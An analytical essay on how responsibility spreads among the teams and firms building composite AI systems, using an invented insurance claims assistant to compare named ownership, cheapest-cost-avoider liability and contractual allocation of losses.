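# Diffusion of responsibility among engineering teams building composite AI systems

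## How composite AI systems are assembled and how responsibility diffuses

A composite AI system is a product that several teams or organisations assemble from a model, tools, data and software. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, may combine a language model from one company, a search service from another and code that a contractor wrote to join them. Diffusion of responsibility, a concept from social psychology, occurs when a person feels less obliged to act, or is less likely to act, because others could act too. In a composite system, each team works on one part, knows that other teams work on the rest, and can believe that preventing a given harm is someone else's job.

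One proposal for dealing with diffused responsibility is to name a single owner for each part of the system. Another is to put the duty on the firm best able to prevent the harm, and a third is to rebuild the working relations between teams. The main test of each is whether it changes what engineers do.

### The parties and what each can see and change

Most composite systems involve four roles. A model provider trains a model and supplies it through paid access over the internet or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A tool builder makes the frameworks, connectors and services that link a model to data and actions. An integrator assembles the parts into a working product, and a deployer puts it to use on real people or tasks. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also count suppliers of data and computing power.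 One organisation can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot.

Each party sees only part of the system. An organisation usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the accountability horizon in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. A model provider knows how it trained and tested its model but may not know what its customers use it for. A deployer knows its own customers and tasks but typically cannot inspect the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model and its use, or has enough control over them, to assess the risks reliably.

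Their argument rests on legal analysis and on how these services work, not on a count of cases. Research on practitioners gives it some support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of such research, describes the position of a service provider that wants to check its system for bias but needs sensitive data held by the application developer, a separate organisation. The review also found that researchers had so far studied supply chains relatively little.

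An integrator's control over a model depends on how the model is supplied. An integrator that downloads the weights can keep the same copy for years, while one that pays for access depends on what the provider chooses to run. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address to which customers' software sends requests. In ordinary software, a new release of a component carries a version number, and developers decide when to adopt it. A hosted model can change even when the code of the product using it does not, which the paper calls behavioral drift.

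Providers also withdraw models altogether, and many integrators respond late. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding, and that many of the failures were silent. The share of late migrations was higher when providers gave less notice, so developers' carelessness does not fully explain the delay.

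### How common and how concentrated the dependencies are

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) roughly measure these dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model providers, searched the web month by month for news of partnerships, deals and investments, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned actors, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The links are mostly partnerships, supply arrangements and investments.

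The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of these ties, and for about 85 per cent of those concerning AI models. Counting supply arrangements alone, 1,019 organisations lie within two steps downstream of Google, 924 within two steps of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI. Cobbe and colleagues expect an organisation to see no further than about two steps along the chain. In one chain in the data, ByteDance gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

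A change at one large provider can affect many products at once, and the makers of those products have little say in it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider depends only slightly on each customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because public documents omit private deals, and a search that starts from model providers will find the most ties around them. Cen and colleagues count reported relationships month by month and do not measure money or use; they think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every field, and they could no longer check the source for four of the others. The map also records only whole organisations, so it cannot show how three teams inside one company divide their work, or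 which products rely on a library that one volunteer maintains.

### An invented example: the claims assistant

In an invented case, an insurer runs an assistant that reads claims and approves or refuses them. A consultancy built it from a lab's model, an open-source agent framework (software that lets a model call other programs and act on the results) and another company's document connector (a service that extracts fields from scanned forms). The connector gives one policy's end date as 03/11/2026, meaning 3 November. The model has always read such dates correctly.

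The lab then updates the model and announces the change in a short release note about improved accuracy. The new version reads the date as 11 March, so claims for summer losses seem to fall after the cover ended. Every team's own tests had passed, but the assistant wrongly refuses 400 of these claims before complaints reveal the pattern.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | The test that passed |
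|---|---|---|---|
| Lab (model provider) | Its training methods and benchmark results | The model | Average accuracy rose |
| Framework volunteers (tool builder) | Their own code and users' bug reports | How data travels between the connector and the model | Data arrived complete |
| Connector company (tool builder) | The forms and the fields it extracts | The format of those fields | Extracted dates matched the forms |
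| Consultancy (integrator) | How the parts fit together, until handover | Instructions to the model, choice of parts, tests of the whole | A full run on old claims, using the earlier model |
| Insurer (deployer) | Claims, refusals and complaints | Whether a person reviews refusals | The weekly refusal rate stayed within its usual range |

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates within families of language models on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy while introducing errors on individual cases that the old version got right. The study also tested warning signs that a user could check while the model runs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, but no single sign predicted these errors across all the tasks and updates.

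Better tests of each part alone might also have missed the fault, because the date format caused no problems until it was used with the new model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes such risks, which arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and may stay hidden until the product is in use. The consultancy had a test of the whole assistant that could have found the error, but nobody reran it with the updated model.

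### Five things that "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" covers several relations that people easily confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, the duties of a role and causation. In the claims case, five questions need separate answers.

**Who caused the harm?** The refusals would not have happened without the lab's update. They also would not have happened if the connector had used an unambiguous date format, if the consultancy had told the model which format to expect, or if the insurer had required a person to check refusals. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) explains that asking whether a harm would have happened without an act shows only whether the act was one causal factor among many. To single out one factor as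 the cause, an investigator also needs a view about what each person could be expected to do.

Somebody needed to re-test the assistant after a model update, but no contract in the example mentions this. The consultancy's work ended at handover, and the insurer thought it had bought a finished product. Whether a team had a task is a separate question from whether it caused harm, since a team can cause harm through something that was never part of its task.

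Feeling responsible is a state of mind, so neither a contract nor a causal inquiry can establish who felt it. An engineer at the consultancy might read the release note and worry about the insurer's claims long after the contract ended, while the insurer's software manager, who was formally in charge of the assistant, might not think about the note at all.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a manager or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

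By this definition, the lab's release note provides transparency but not accountability, because it gives no particular forum the right to question the lab. The insurer must answer to its regulator, and the consultancy must answer to the insurer, at least while it hopes for more work. The framework's volunteers answer to almost nobody with power over them. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but Bovens adds that it is also about prevention and anticipation. An engineer who expects to have to explain a decision may take more care over it.

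Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. The insurer owes the 400 customers whatever their policies promise, whichever supplier caused the error. It may be able to recover the money from the consultancy or the lab, depending on the law and on its contracts, in which suppliers often disclaim responsibility. Even if a firm pays in full, its engineers may not learn what caused the error.

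Allocation schemes are the rules, contracts, laws and practices that determine who must do what about a risk. Different schemes affect different items in this list. For example, naming an owner changes who has the task, and a new statute may change who is liable, but neither guarantees that anyone will feel more responsible or run another test.

### Diffusion, many hands, uncertainty and blame-shifting

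Suppose the lab's release note goes to a shared channel with twelve readers at the consultancy, the connector company and the insurer. One engineer would re-run the claims test if nobody else had seen the note, but does nothing because eleven others have. This is diffusion of responsibility, which John Darley and Bibb Latané studied in 1968 with a staged medical emergency. If the engineer would have ignored the note even as its only reader, because of overwork or lack of interest, diffusion of responsibility does not explain the refusals.

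When many people help produce an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to a policy in many ways. He argued that the usual remedies, based on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the notion of moral responsibility. He favored personal responsibility, which depends on what each official caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

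Diffusion of responsibility affects how people feel and act while they can still prevent a harm. The problem of many hands usually arises afterwards, when someone tries to work out who was responsible. Either can occur without the other. In the claims case, every engineer could have worked conscientiously, and an investigator might still struggle to say who was at fault for the refusals. Conversely, two on-call engineers can each leave an alarm for the other to handle, even though an investigator can tell from the log exactly who saw it.

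Thompson examines an excuse that belongs to both problems: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." He argues that if it clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. He accepts that this does not solve everything, because a disaster can be far larger than the sum of the individual faults behind it. He also proposes appointing people with enough knowledge and independence to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that someone is answerable for the next failure.

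In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and made it one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four for machine learning. First, when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Second, developers treat "bugs" as inevitable, so an error no longer looks like anyone's fault, and the statistical nature of machine learning makes this easier to say. Third, people blame the computer, although it cannot bear moral blame. Fourth, software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for what those products do.

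Nissenbaum feared that increasingly nobody would answer for a harm, "whether due to genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance", as Cooper and colleagues put it. Puzzlement and avoidance are both distinct from diffusion of responsibility.

Genuine puzzlement is honest uncertainty about who does what. The connector company's engineers may not know that an insurer uses their date field to refuse claims, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that knowledge of risks often stays inside one supplier, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. These engineers are not leaving the work to others, and they may act as soon as someone tells them about the problem. Telling twelve people at once, however, might not reduce diffusion. Ignorance is also not always an excuse. Thompson holds a person in charge responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable.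 An integrator that builds on a hosted model can expect the model to change, even if it cannot foresee a confusion over dates.

Intentional avoidance includes blame-shifting, in which people who know or suspect that they contributed to a problem blame someone else. Hopkins and colleagues describe how composite systems make this easier. An update to a base model can introduce errors into a product without the deployer knowing about it or being able to reverse it. The deployer can then blame the update, the provider can blame the way the deployer integrated the model, and poor records make either claim hard to refute. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which harmed customers may go from one support desk to the next without finding redress. Their analysis describes the relationships between the parties, but it does not measure how often such disputes happen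 or how many of the firms are sincere.

Writers on AI often call all of this "diffusion". *No One to Blame* (2026) more carefully separates the spread of accountability within an organisation from its spread between organisations, and both from shifting blame onto the AI system or its users. But the diffusion it describes is a dilution of accountability, which is closer to the problem of many hands than to the effect psychologists describe. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator of the 400 refusals would need evidence about individuals: who opened the release note, whether any of them asked who would re-run the test, and what each firm wrote about the update before the complaints arrived.

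## The view that every component needs one named owner

In the claims case, twelve people could read the lab's release note, but none had the job of acting on it. Supporters of named ownership would give that job to one person before the note arrives. They argue that people don't feel a duty when everyone shares it, so each component, each interface between components and each known risk should have one named owner.

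Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for 34 years, told Congress in 1961 that responsibility "may only reside and inhere in a single individual" (quoted in Cantonwine, 2014, *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*). He argued that if people cannot identify that individual after a failure, then nobody was ever really responsible.

Rickover also wanted everyone in his programme to feel personally responsible, and he said that people who share a responsibility each keep their full portion of it. Besides this claim about what people owe, the case for naming owners depends on a claim about how they behave. The claim is that an engineer who can leave a task to eleven colleagues often will, but will do it once they are its named owner.

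Naming an owner also helps people who don't know who is responsible for what. Lashinsky (2011) reported in *How Apple works* that the action list from an effective meeting at Apple has an owner's name beside each item. Employees looking for the right contact ask, "Who's the DRI [directly responsible individual] on that?"

### Directly responsible individuals and responsibility matrices

DRI stands for "directly responsible individual". The software company GitLab borrowed the practice from Apple and publishes its rules in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*. A DRI must get a project done or find the resources to do it. Other people may do most of the work, but the DRI consults them, divides up the tasks and has the final say. DRIs do not have to explain their decisions to the people who advised them, because GitLab fears that having to convince everyone would lead people to launch projects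 "under the radar".

When a project fails, the directly responsible individual (DRI) usually takes the blame. GitLab gives the example of Scott Forstall, an Apple executive who had to resign after refusing to sign an apology for the company's faulty maps app.

A directly responsible individual (DRI) answers more for results than for the reasons behind their decisions. This is weak accountability by Bovens's definition, which requires an actor to justify their conduct. It may suit a product launch better than a safety check, where someone should question the reasons for skipping a test before the outcome is known.

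A responsibility matrix is a table that records people's roles in many tasks. The common RACI version marks who is Responsible for doing each task, who is Accountable for it, who is Consulted for advice, and who is Informed. Informed people only receive updates, often after the work is finished. GitLab makes the DRI both responsible and accountable. All twelve readers of the release note were informed, but drawing up a matrix would have shown that no one was responsible. A matrix by itself carries no authority and no penalty for failure, so both have to come from people's jobs or contracts.

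### Code-owner files

A code-owner file assigns people to parts of a program. The code-hosting service GitHub announced the feature in *Introducing code owners* (2017). Each line gives a pattern that matches certain files, such as everything in one folder, followed by the people or teams who own them. When a developer proposes a change to one of those files, GitHub automatically asks the owners to review it.

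GitHub's *About code owners* explains that an administrator can require a code owner's approval before anyone can add a change to the shared code. An owner who ignores the request then only delays the change. If approval is optional, the change can go ahead without them. GitHub itself doesn't penalize an owner who approves a bad change.

The file does not guarantee a single owner. Where a line lists several people, any one of them can approve a change, so each can still wait for another to do it. Meta later studied this problem in an experiment with its own reviewers. A folder can also have no owner, in which case anyone with permission to edit the code can approve changes to it.

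GitHub sends a review request only when someone proposes changing a file. A lab can update a hosted model without any change to the consultancy's code, so the update in the claims case would not have triggered a request.

### "You build it, you run it"

In *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 ACM Queue interview, Amazon's chief technology officer described how the company had split its website, once a single large application, into hundreds of services. The parts of the old application shared code and databases, and there was "no clear ownership". Each new service had a team that was "completely responsible" for it, from deciding what it should do to designing, building and operating it. Vogels summed up the rule as "You build it, you run it", in contrast to the traditional practice elsewhere, where developers handed finished software to a separate operations department and forgot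 about it.

The teams choose their own tools and work as independently as possible. Vogels said the rule improved services because developers who run their own software see how it behaves every day and hear from customers. If that is right, the rule works partly by giving engineers information, which would help even those who already felt responsible.

A team still has several members, and one of them is on call each shift. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the practice among its site reliability engineers, who keep large services running. The engineer on duty must respond to an alert within an agreed time, typically five minutes for an urgent service and 30 for a less urgent one. The engineer then assesses the fault and works on a fix, with authority to change the running system and call in its developers. In some teams, a second engineer takes any alert the first misses.

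These owners face milder consequences for failure than a DRI might. After a significant incident, the team writes a report that concentrates on events and avoids blaming individuals, because Google wants the report to prevent a repeat. If a service causes too much trouble, the reliability engineers can also "give back the pager" by asking the developers to handle all its alerts until it meets an agreed standard.

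On-call cover needs a lot of people. Google assumes two engineers on call at any time, in week-long shifts, and lets each spend at most a quarter of their time on call. A team at one site therefore needs at least eight engineers. The volunteers who maintain the claims assistant's framework probably could not provide that level of cover.

### Sign-off by a licensed engineer

In some fields of engineering in the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the final plans. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes this as "direct control and personal supervision". The engineer must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them, so checking finished drawings is not enough.

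Under the Alabama Administrative Code, responsible charge includes legal responsibility for the work. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, requires full professional knowledge and control of the work, according to its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024). An engineer there who seals someone else's work without being in responsible charge of it commits misconduct under *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101*.

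Sign-off thus ties named ownership more closely to control than a matrix or a code-owner file does. An engineer can refuse to seal the plans, and must refuse if somebody else controlled the work. By this standard, nobody at the consultancy could sign off on the whole claims assistant, because nobody there controls or fully understands the lab's model.

### Owners for the claims assistant

The connector is the easiest part to assign. Its maker can name one engineer as owner of the extracted fields, who can change their format and must document it. That engineer might have chosen an unambiguous format such as 2026-11-03, but had no sign of a fault because every extracted date matched its form.

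The model update needs an owner at the lab and another at the insurer. A release manager at the lab can own the decision to ship the new version and the wording of the release note. Somebody at the insurer has to read the note and ask for a new test. If the lab has already switched versions, that person also needs the authority to send refusals to a human reviewer until the test result is in. The obvious candidate is the insurer's software manager, who was formally in charge of the assistant but whose job had not included this task.

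The join is the point where the model interprets the date from the connector. Its owner would re-run the old claims whenever the connector or the model changed, and hold back the assistant if the test failed. An engineer at the consultancy could do this until handover. After that, the insurer would have to appoint one of its own staff and obtain the tests along with the product, or pay the consultancy to continue.

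Companies easily leave the join between components without an owner because they assign owners to things they can list, such as files, services and products. In this case, the join depended on an unwritten assumption that the model would read 03/11 as 3 November. Tests and certificates for single components can miss such gaps too. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes such a gap behind the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of software, but no certificate covers how it works with pilots and hardware in flight.

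Dividing into services left Amazon with the same difficulty. When his interviewer asked about headaches, Vogels wondered how to ensure that pieces developed in parallel would work together "now and in the future", and said Amazon had no simple answers for testing them.

A component can also lose its owner. GitLab recorded in 2021 that the handbook describing its directly responsible individual (DRI) system had lost its own DRI when the company dissolved the group that maintained it. The claims assistant lost its best-informed engineers at handover.

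According to *Engineering DRI for Large-Scale Initiatives*, GitLab appoints a DRI for the whole of a large project before dividing the work into tasks. The insurer could likewise name an owner for the whole assistant before hiring the consultancy, and keep that person in the job after handover.

### Owners without authority

A named owner may be someone who could not have prevented the harm. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

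One of Elish's cases involves a composite system. In 2018 a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, although research in aviation had shown that people do this badly. The driver was looking down before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

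Elish studied a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so the study cannot show how common such blame is. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

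These cases concern operators, but a formally appointed owner can be just as powerless. *No One to Blame* calls this "nominal responsibility". The researchers interviewed 27 AI professionals and found the theme in three of 248 coded passages, though they caution that their counts do not measure prevalence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. A clerk at the insurer would be in a similar position if they had to approve hundreds of refusals and saw only the model's stated reasons.

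Supporters of named ownership reply that the named owner must also have authority. GitLab considers it most important that DRIs are "empowered". Lashinsky reports that Steve Jobs used to tell new vice presidents about a janitor who could not empty a bin because someone had changed the lock. That excuse was acceptable from the janitor but would not be from a vice president, who could presumably get a key. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) states that people who answer for an organisation's results need discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment. People in moral crumple zones fear punishment but lack the discretion. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) likewise calls for examining who has control across boards, suppliers, specialist teams and front-line staff, so that naming an executive does not become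 an excuse for concentrating blame.

This is a good rule for appointing owners, but companies may not follow it. A manager can easily list someone as an owner, but letting that person stop a product may cost money. Even GitLab makes rare exceptions, mostly for projects that involve three or more functions or carry large risks. Someone else may then make the final decision, while the DRI remains responsible for carrying it out. Connecting the components of a composite system is likely to be that kind of project. To check the authority of the claims assistant's owner, a company could ask whether they could stop automatic refusals tonight without anyone's permission.

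### Suppliers outside the owner's reach

A company can appoint owners among its own staff but not its suppliers'. On GitHub, only people with permission to edit a repository can write its code-owner file or be listed in it, so the insurer cannot name an owner for the lab's code or the connector company's. Amazon could order its own teams to run what they built, but the insurer has no such power over the lab, and the framework's volunteers may never have heard of the insurer.

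Rickover's testimony suggests a reply: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." If buying a component is a form of delegation, the insurer remains responsible for what it does with the component. In *No One to Blame*, a machine-learning engineer imagined that AI developers might copy manufacturers who blame their suppliers, saying "I am just using someone else's component". Rickover would have rejected this excuse, and by his reasoning the insurer should appoint an owner for its use of each supplier's part. The owner tests the part, follows the supplier's notices and can arrange a replacement. The insurer can also ask for a named contact in the contract.

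In the claims case this might well have been enough, because the insurer could have re-run the old claims or sent refusals to a person without the lab's help. An owner at the insurer can do much less when only the lab can fix the problem. Nobody at the insurer can keep an old model running after the lab withdraws it, or find out what the lab changed in training. A contract could require the lab to help, but as *No One to Blame* notes, dominant model providers set the terms for the companies that build on them. Blaming the owner at the insurer for the lab's choices would create another moral crumple zone, since the people able to choose differently work at the lab.

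## The view that the firm best able to prevent harm should bear the duty

An owner at the insurer can test the lab's model but cannot change it. Another approach, from the economic study of law, would make the firm that can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for that harm, and let that firm decide what each of its engineers should do.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He held that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do so by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party pays even if it was not careless, because the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take precautions that would cost anyone else more.

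### From a firm's costs to an engineer's work

The rule prevents harm only if firms respond to the costs they expect to bear and their managers then direct engineers to take the precaution.

A precaution that costs *B* and lowers the chance of a harm from *p* to *r* is worth taking if *B* is less than (*p* − *r*) × *L*, where *L* is the total loss to everyone affected. A firm that expects to pay only part of that loss, *D*, will compare *B* with (*p* − *r*) × *D* instead. Calabresi's rule makes the firm with the lowest *B* liable for all of *L*.

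The following figures for the claims assistant are invented. Each model update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault as serious as the date error. Such a fault costs 400 customers €425 each, because they borrow money or live with unrepaired damage while they wait. Reopening the claims costs the insurer another €30,000 in staff time, bringing the total loss to €200,000. The valid claims don't count towards this loss, since the insurer owed that money anyway. Re-running old claims costs the insurer €2,000 per update and catches nine such faults in ten, so it cuts the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.9 × €200,000, or €9,000 per update.

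An insurer that had to cover the whole €200,000 would run the test, but one that bore only its own €30,000 would have no financial reason to, because the test costs more than the €1,350 it would expect to save.

Even a firm that bears the whole loss may not give its engineers anything new to do, since it could instead buy insurance, raise its prices or withdraw the product. How often liability affects engineers' work is an empirical question, but in theory the form of liability also matters. If a firm pays only when it knew of a risk, looking for risks can expose it to liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study of British and EU regulation, warns that thorough monitoring creates evidence against the firm that does it, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The warning concerns regulators, but it applies equally to negligence lawsuits. Strict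 liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was at fault, removes that particular reason to stay ignorant.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability may stop deployers from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure their exposure. They propose a legal registry for agents as the remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Calabresi's framework allows for this outcome, because giving up an activity is one way to avoid its accidents, but the outcome is good only if the activity was worth less than the harm it caused.

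### The case for the model provider

In the claims case, only the lab could change the model or postpone the update. The lab also knew that the model had changed, and it was the most likely to know how the model had changed.

Scale may be an even better reason to place the duty on the lab. Suppose the lab could test how its model reads ambiguous dates from all the common document connectors for €30,000 per update, and that this test also catches nine faults in ten. The test would be a waste for one insurer alone. But if 100 customers are exposed to the same fault, their separate tests cost €2,000 each, or €200,000 in total. At these prices, the lab becomes the cheapest preventer once more than 15 customers share the fault. The largest model providers have hundreds of downstream organisations, so many faults could pass that threshold.

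Smaller firms may also be unable to do the work, however much they spend. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Brown therefore wants these companies to have ways to pass problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. A duty on the provider would give it a reason to respond to such reports.

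The lab is at a great disadvantage because it would have to guess that someone uses a date to refuse insurance claims. It also cannot easily estimate *L*, since a misread date that is harmless in a photo album might cause serious harm in a hospital. A lab that had to pay for every such loss might forbid the riskier uses, or charge the photo album's maker for risks that the hospital creates.

A review in the online law journal Jotwell of work by Cobbe and colleagues raises a political objection. Big providers are attractive targets for regulators because their place in the chain is stable, but they also have the resources to shape the rules. Duties that only they can afford to meet could protect them from new competitors.

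### The case for the deployer

The insurer knew what a wrong date would do and decided how much to automate. It could have had someone read a sample of refusals each week, which requires no understanding of the model. That check would also have caught faults from the connector, the framework or the insurer's own policy database, so paying for it would have guarded against many risks.

A harmed customer also knows who the insurer is, but may never have heard of the lab and would struggle to prove anything about its training methods. If the law lets customers claim from the insurer in every case, the insurer can work out how much each supplier owes later.

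Tribunals and regulators have tended to reject deployers' attempts to shift responsibility elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal rejected, as Blycha and colleagues note. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, it said that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument. Both decisions held the deployer responsible for its system's results, but neither had to consider whether a supplier could have prevented the harm more easily.

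Lawyers disagree about how much a deployer can foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictability is no excuse. The usual legal test is whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have made agents' excesses a familiar kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues have the better argument in the claims case, because the insurer could foresee that the system might misread forms after an update, even if it could not foresee this particular misreading.

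A firm may foresee a harm without being able to prevent it. Human review works well for refusals, which are few enough to sample and easy to reverse, but it would do little for an insurer whose assistant had sent customers' medical records to strangers because of a weakness in the model. The lab might be the only firm with an affordable remedy for that. The firm that can prevent harm most cheaply may therefore differ from one risk to the next within a single product, and a rule that always assigns the duty to the deployer, or always to the provider, will sometimes place it on the wrong firm.

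### Sharing the duty by contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators allocate responsibility according to each firm's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent the harm, rather than look for one responsible firm. The regulated firm that uses the system, such as a bank or an insurer, would remain the primary responsible party, but its suppliers would have duties too. The authors argue that putting the full burden on one firm would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells AI services to many such firms, funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for its views.

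The four criteria do not single out one firm in the claims case:

| Criterion | Lab | Connector company | Consultancy | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Changed how the model reads dates | Used an ambiguous format | Left the format unexplained to the model | Refused claims without human review |
| Knowledge | Knew the model had changed | Knew the date format | Knew how the parts fitted together | Knew what a refusal means for a customer |
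| Control | The model | The format | The whole assistant, until handover | Refusals |
| Preventive capacity | Could test for many customers at once | Could change the format cheaply | Could re-run old claims, if someone paid it | Could re-run old claims or review refusals |

A regulator could use such a table to give each firm a specific task. However, the proposal does not rank the criteria, so a regulator could easily conclude from the table that all four firms are somewhat responsible, which is roughly what the firms already believed. A shared duty improves on the old arrangement only if it is divided into separate tasks. For instance, the lab could be required to describe changes to the model, and the insurer to re-run its claims when it gets the description.

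Calabresi's rule is more decisive, but someone must identify the firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Jotwell reviewer doubts that this is always possible in AI supply chains, because it may be impossible to tell even which combination of firms caused a given output, and the chain may change each time the system runs. This objection is stronger against liability for fault than against Calabresi's rule, because a firm can sometimes prevent a harm cheaply without knowing its cause, as the insurer could by sampling refusals. The objection still applies to Calabresi's rule when a precaution depends on knowing the cause.

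Calabresi expected that courts would sometimes choose the wrong party, so he suggested that in doubtful cases they place the loss on the party who can most easily pay somebody else to prevent it, whom he called the "best briber". An insurer that bears the loss can pay the consultancy to keep testing or the lab for advance notice of updates. If such bargains were easy, it would matter much less which firm the law chose at first.

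### What contracts do with the losses

AI suppliers and their customers often find it hard to strike bargains, partly because customers lack information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a deployer could in theory contract for everything its suppliers know about a model's risks, but suppliers guard their secrets, and the deployer has to know enough to ask for the right information. The paper also predicts that suppliers will resist making promises about agents' behaviour, because the main risk is that an agent will do something unexpected, which is hard to predict and therefore hard to price.

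Standard terms mostly protect whoever wrote them. The MIT Licence, one of the most common open-source licences, lets anyone use a program free of charge, but provides it "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any damages. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend paying customers against certain claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as claims arising from the customer's own data or from combining the service with other products. Both companies otherwise disclaimed most warranties and capped most of their liability at about a year's fees. A customer can therefore have an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses) for a copyright dispute but almost no protection against losses from a wrong answer.

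Some firms that deal with the public or with business clients also pass losses on. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

For the claims assistant, suppose that the contracts follow this pattern:

| Supplier | Invented term | Effect after the date error |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Indemnity for intellectual property claims only; other liability capped at a year's fees, €5,000 | Pays €5,000 at most, and only if the insurer can prove a breach |
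| Framework volunteers | Software "as is", with no liability | Pay nothing |
| Connector company | Extracted fields will match the forms | Pays nothing, because the fields did match |
| Consultancy | Will fix defects reported within 90 days of handover | Pays nothing, because the period is over |

The insurer still owes its customers their valid claims, which are now late, and it bears the €30,000 cost of reopening them. Customers bear the other €170,000 unless their policies or the local law on late payment entitle them to some compensation for the delay. Neither the insurer nor any supplier has accepted that loss. Customers who never complained may also lose their whole claim if nobody looks for them.

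The cap also removes the lab's financial reason to run its test. The €30,000 test would save 100 customers and the people they serve an expected €900,000 per update. But if the lab can owe each customer no more than €5,000, the test saves the lab at most 100 × 0.05 × 0.9 × €5,000, or €22,500. The insurer, which bears €30,000 of the loss, has no financial reason to run its own test either, so neither test takes place under these contracts, even though both are well worth their cost to society.

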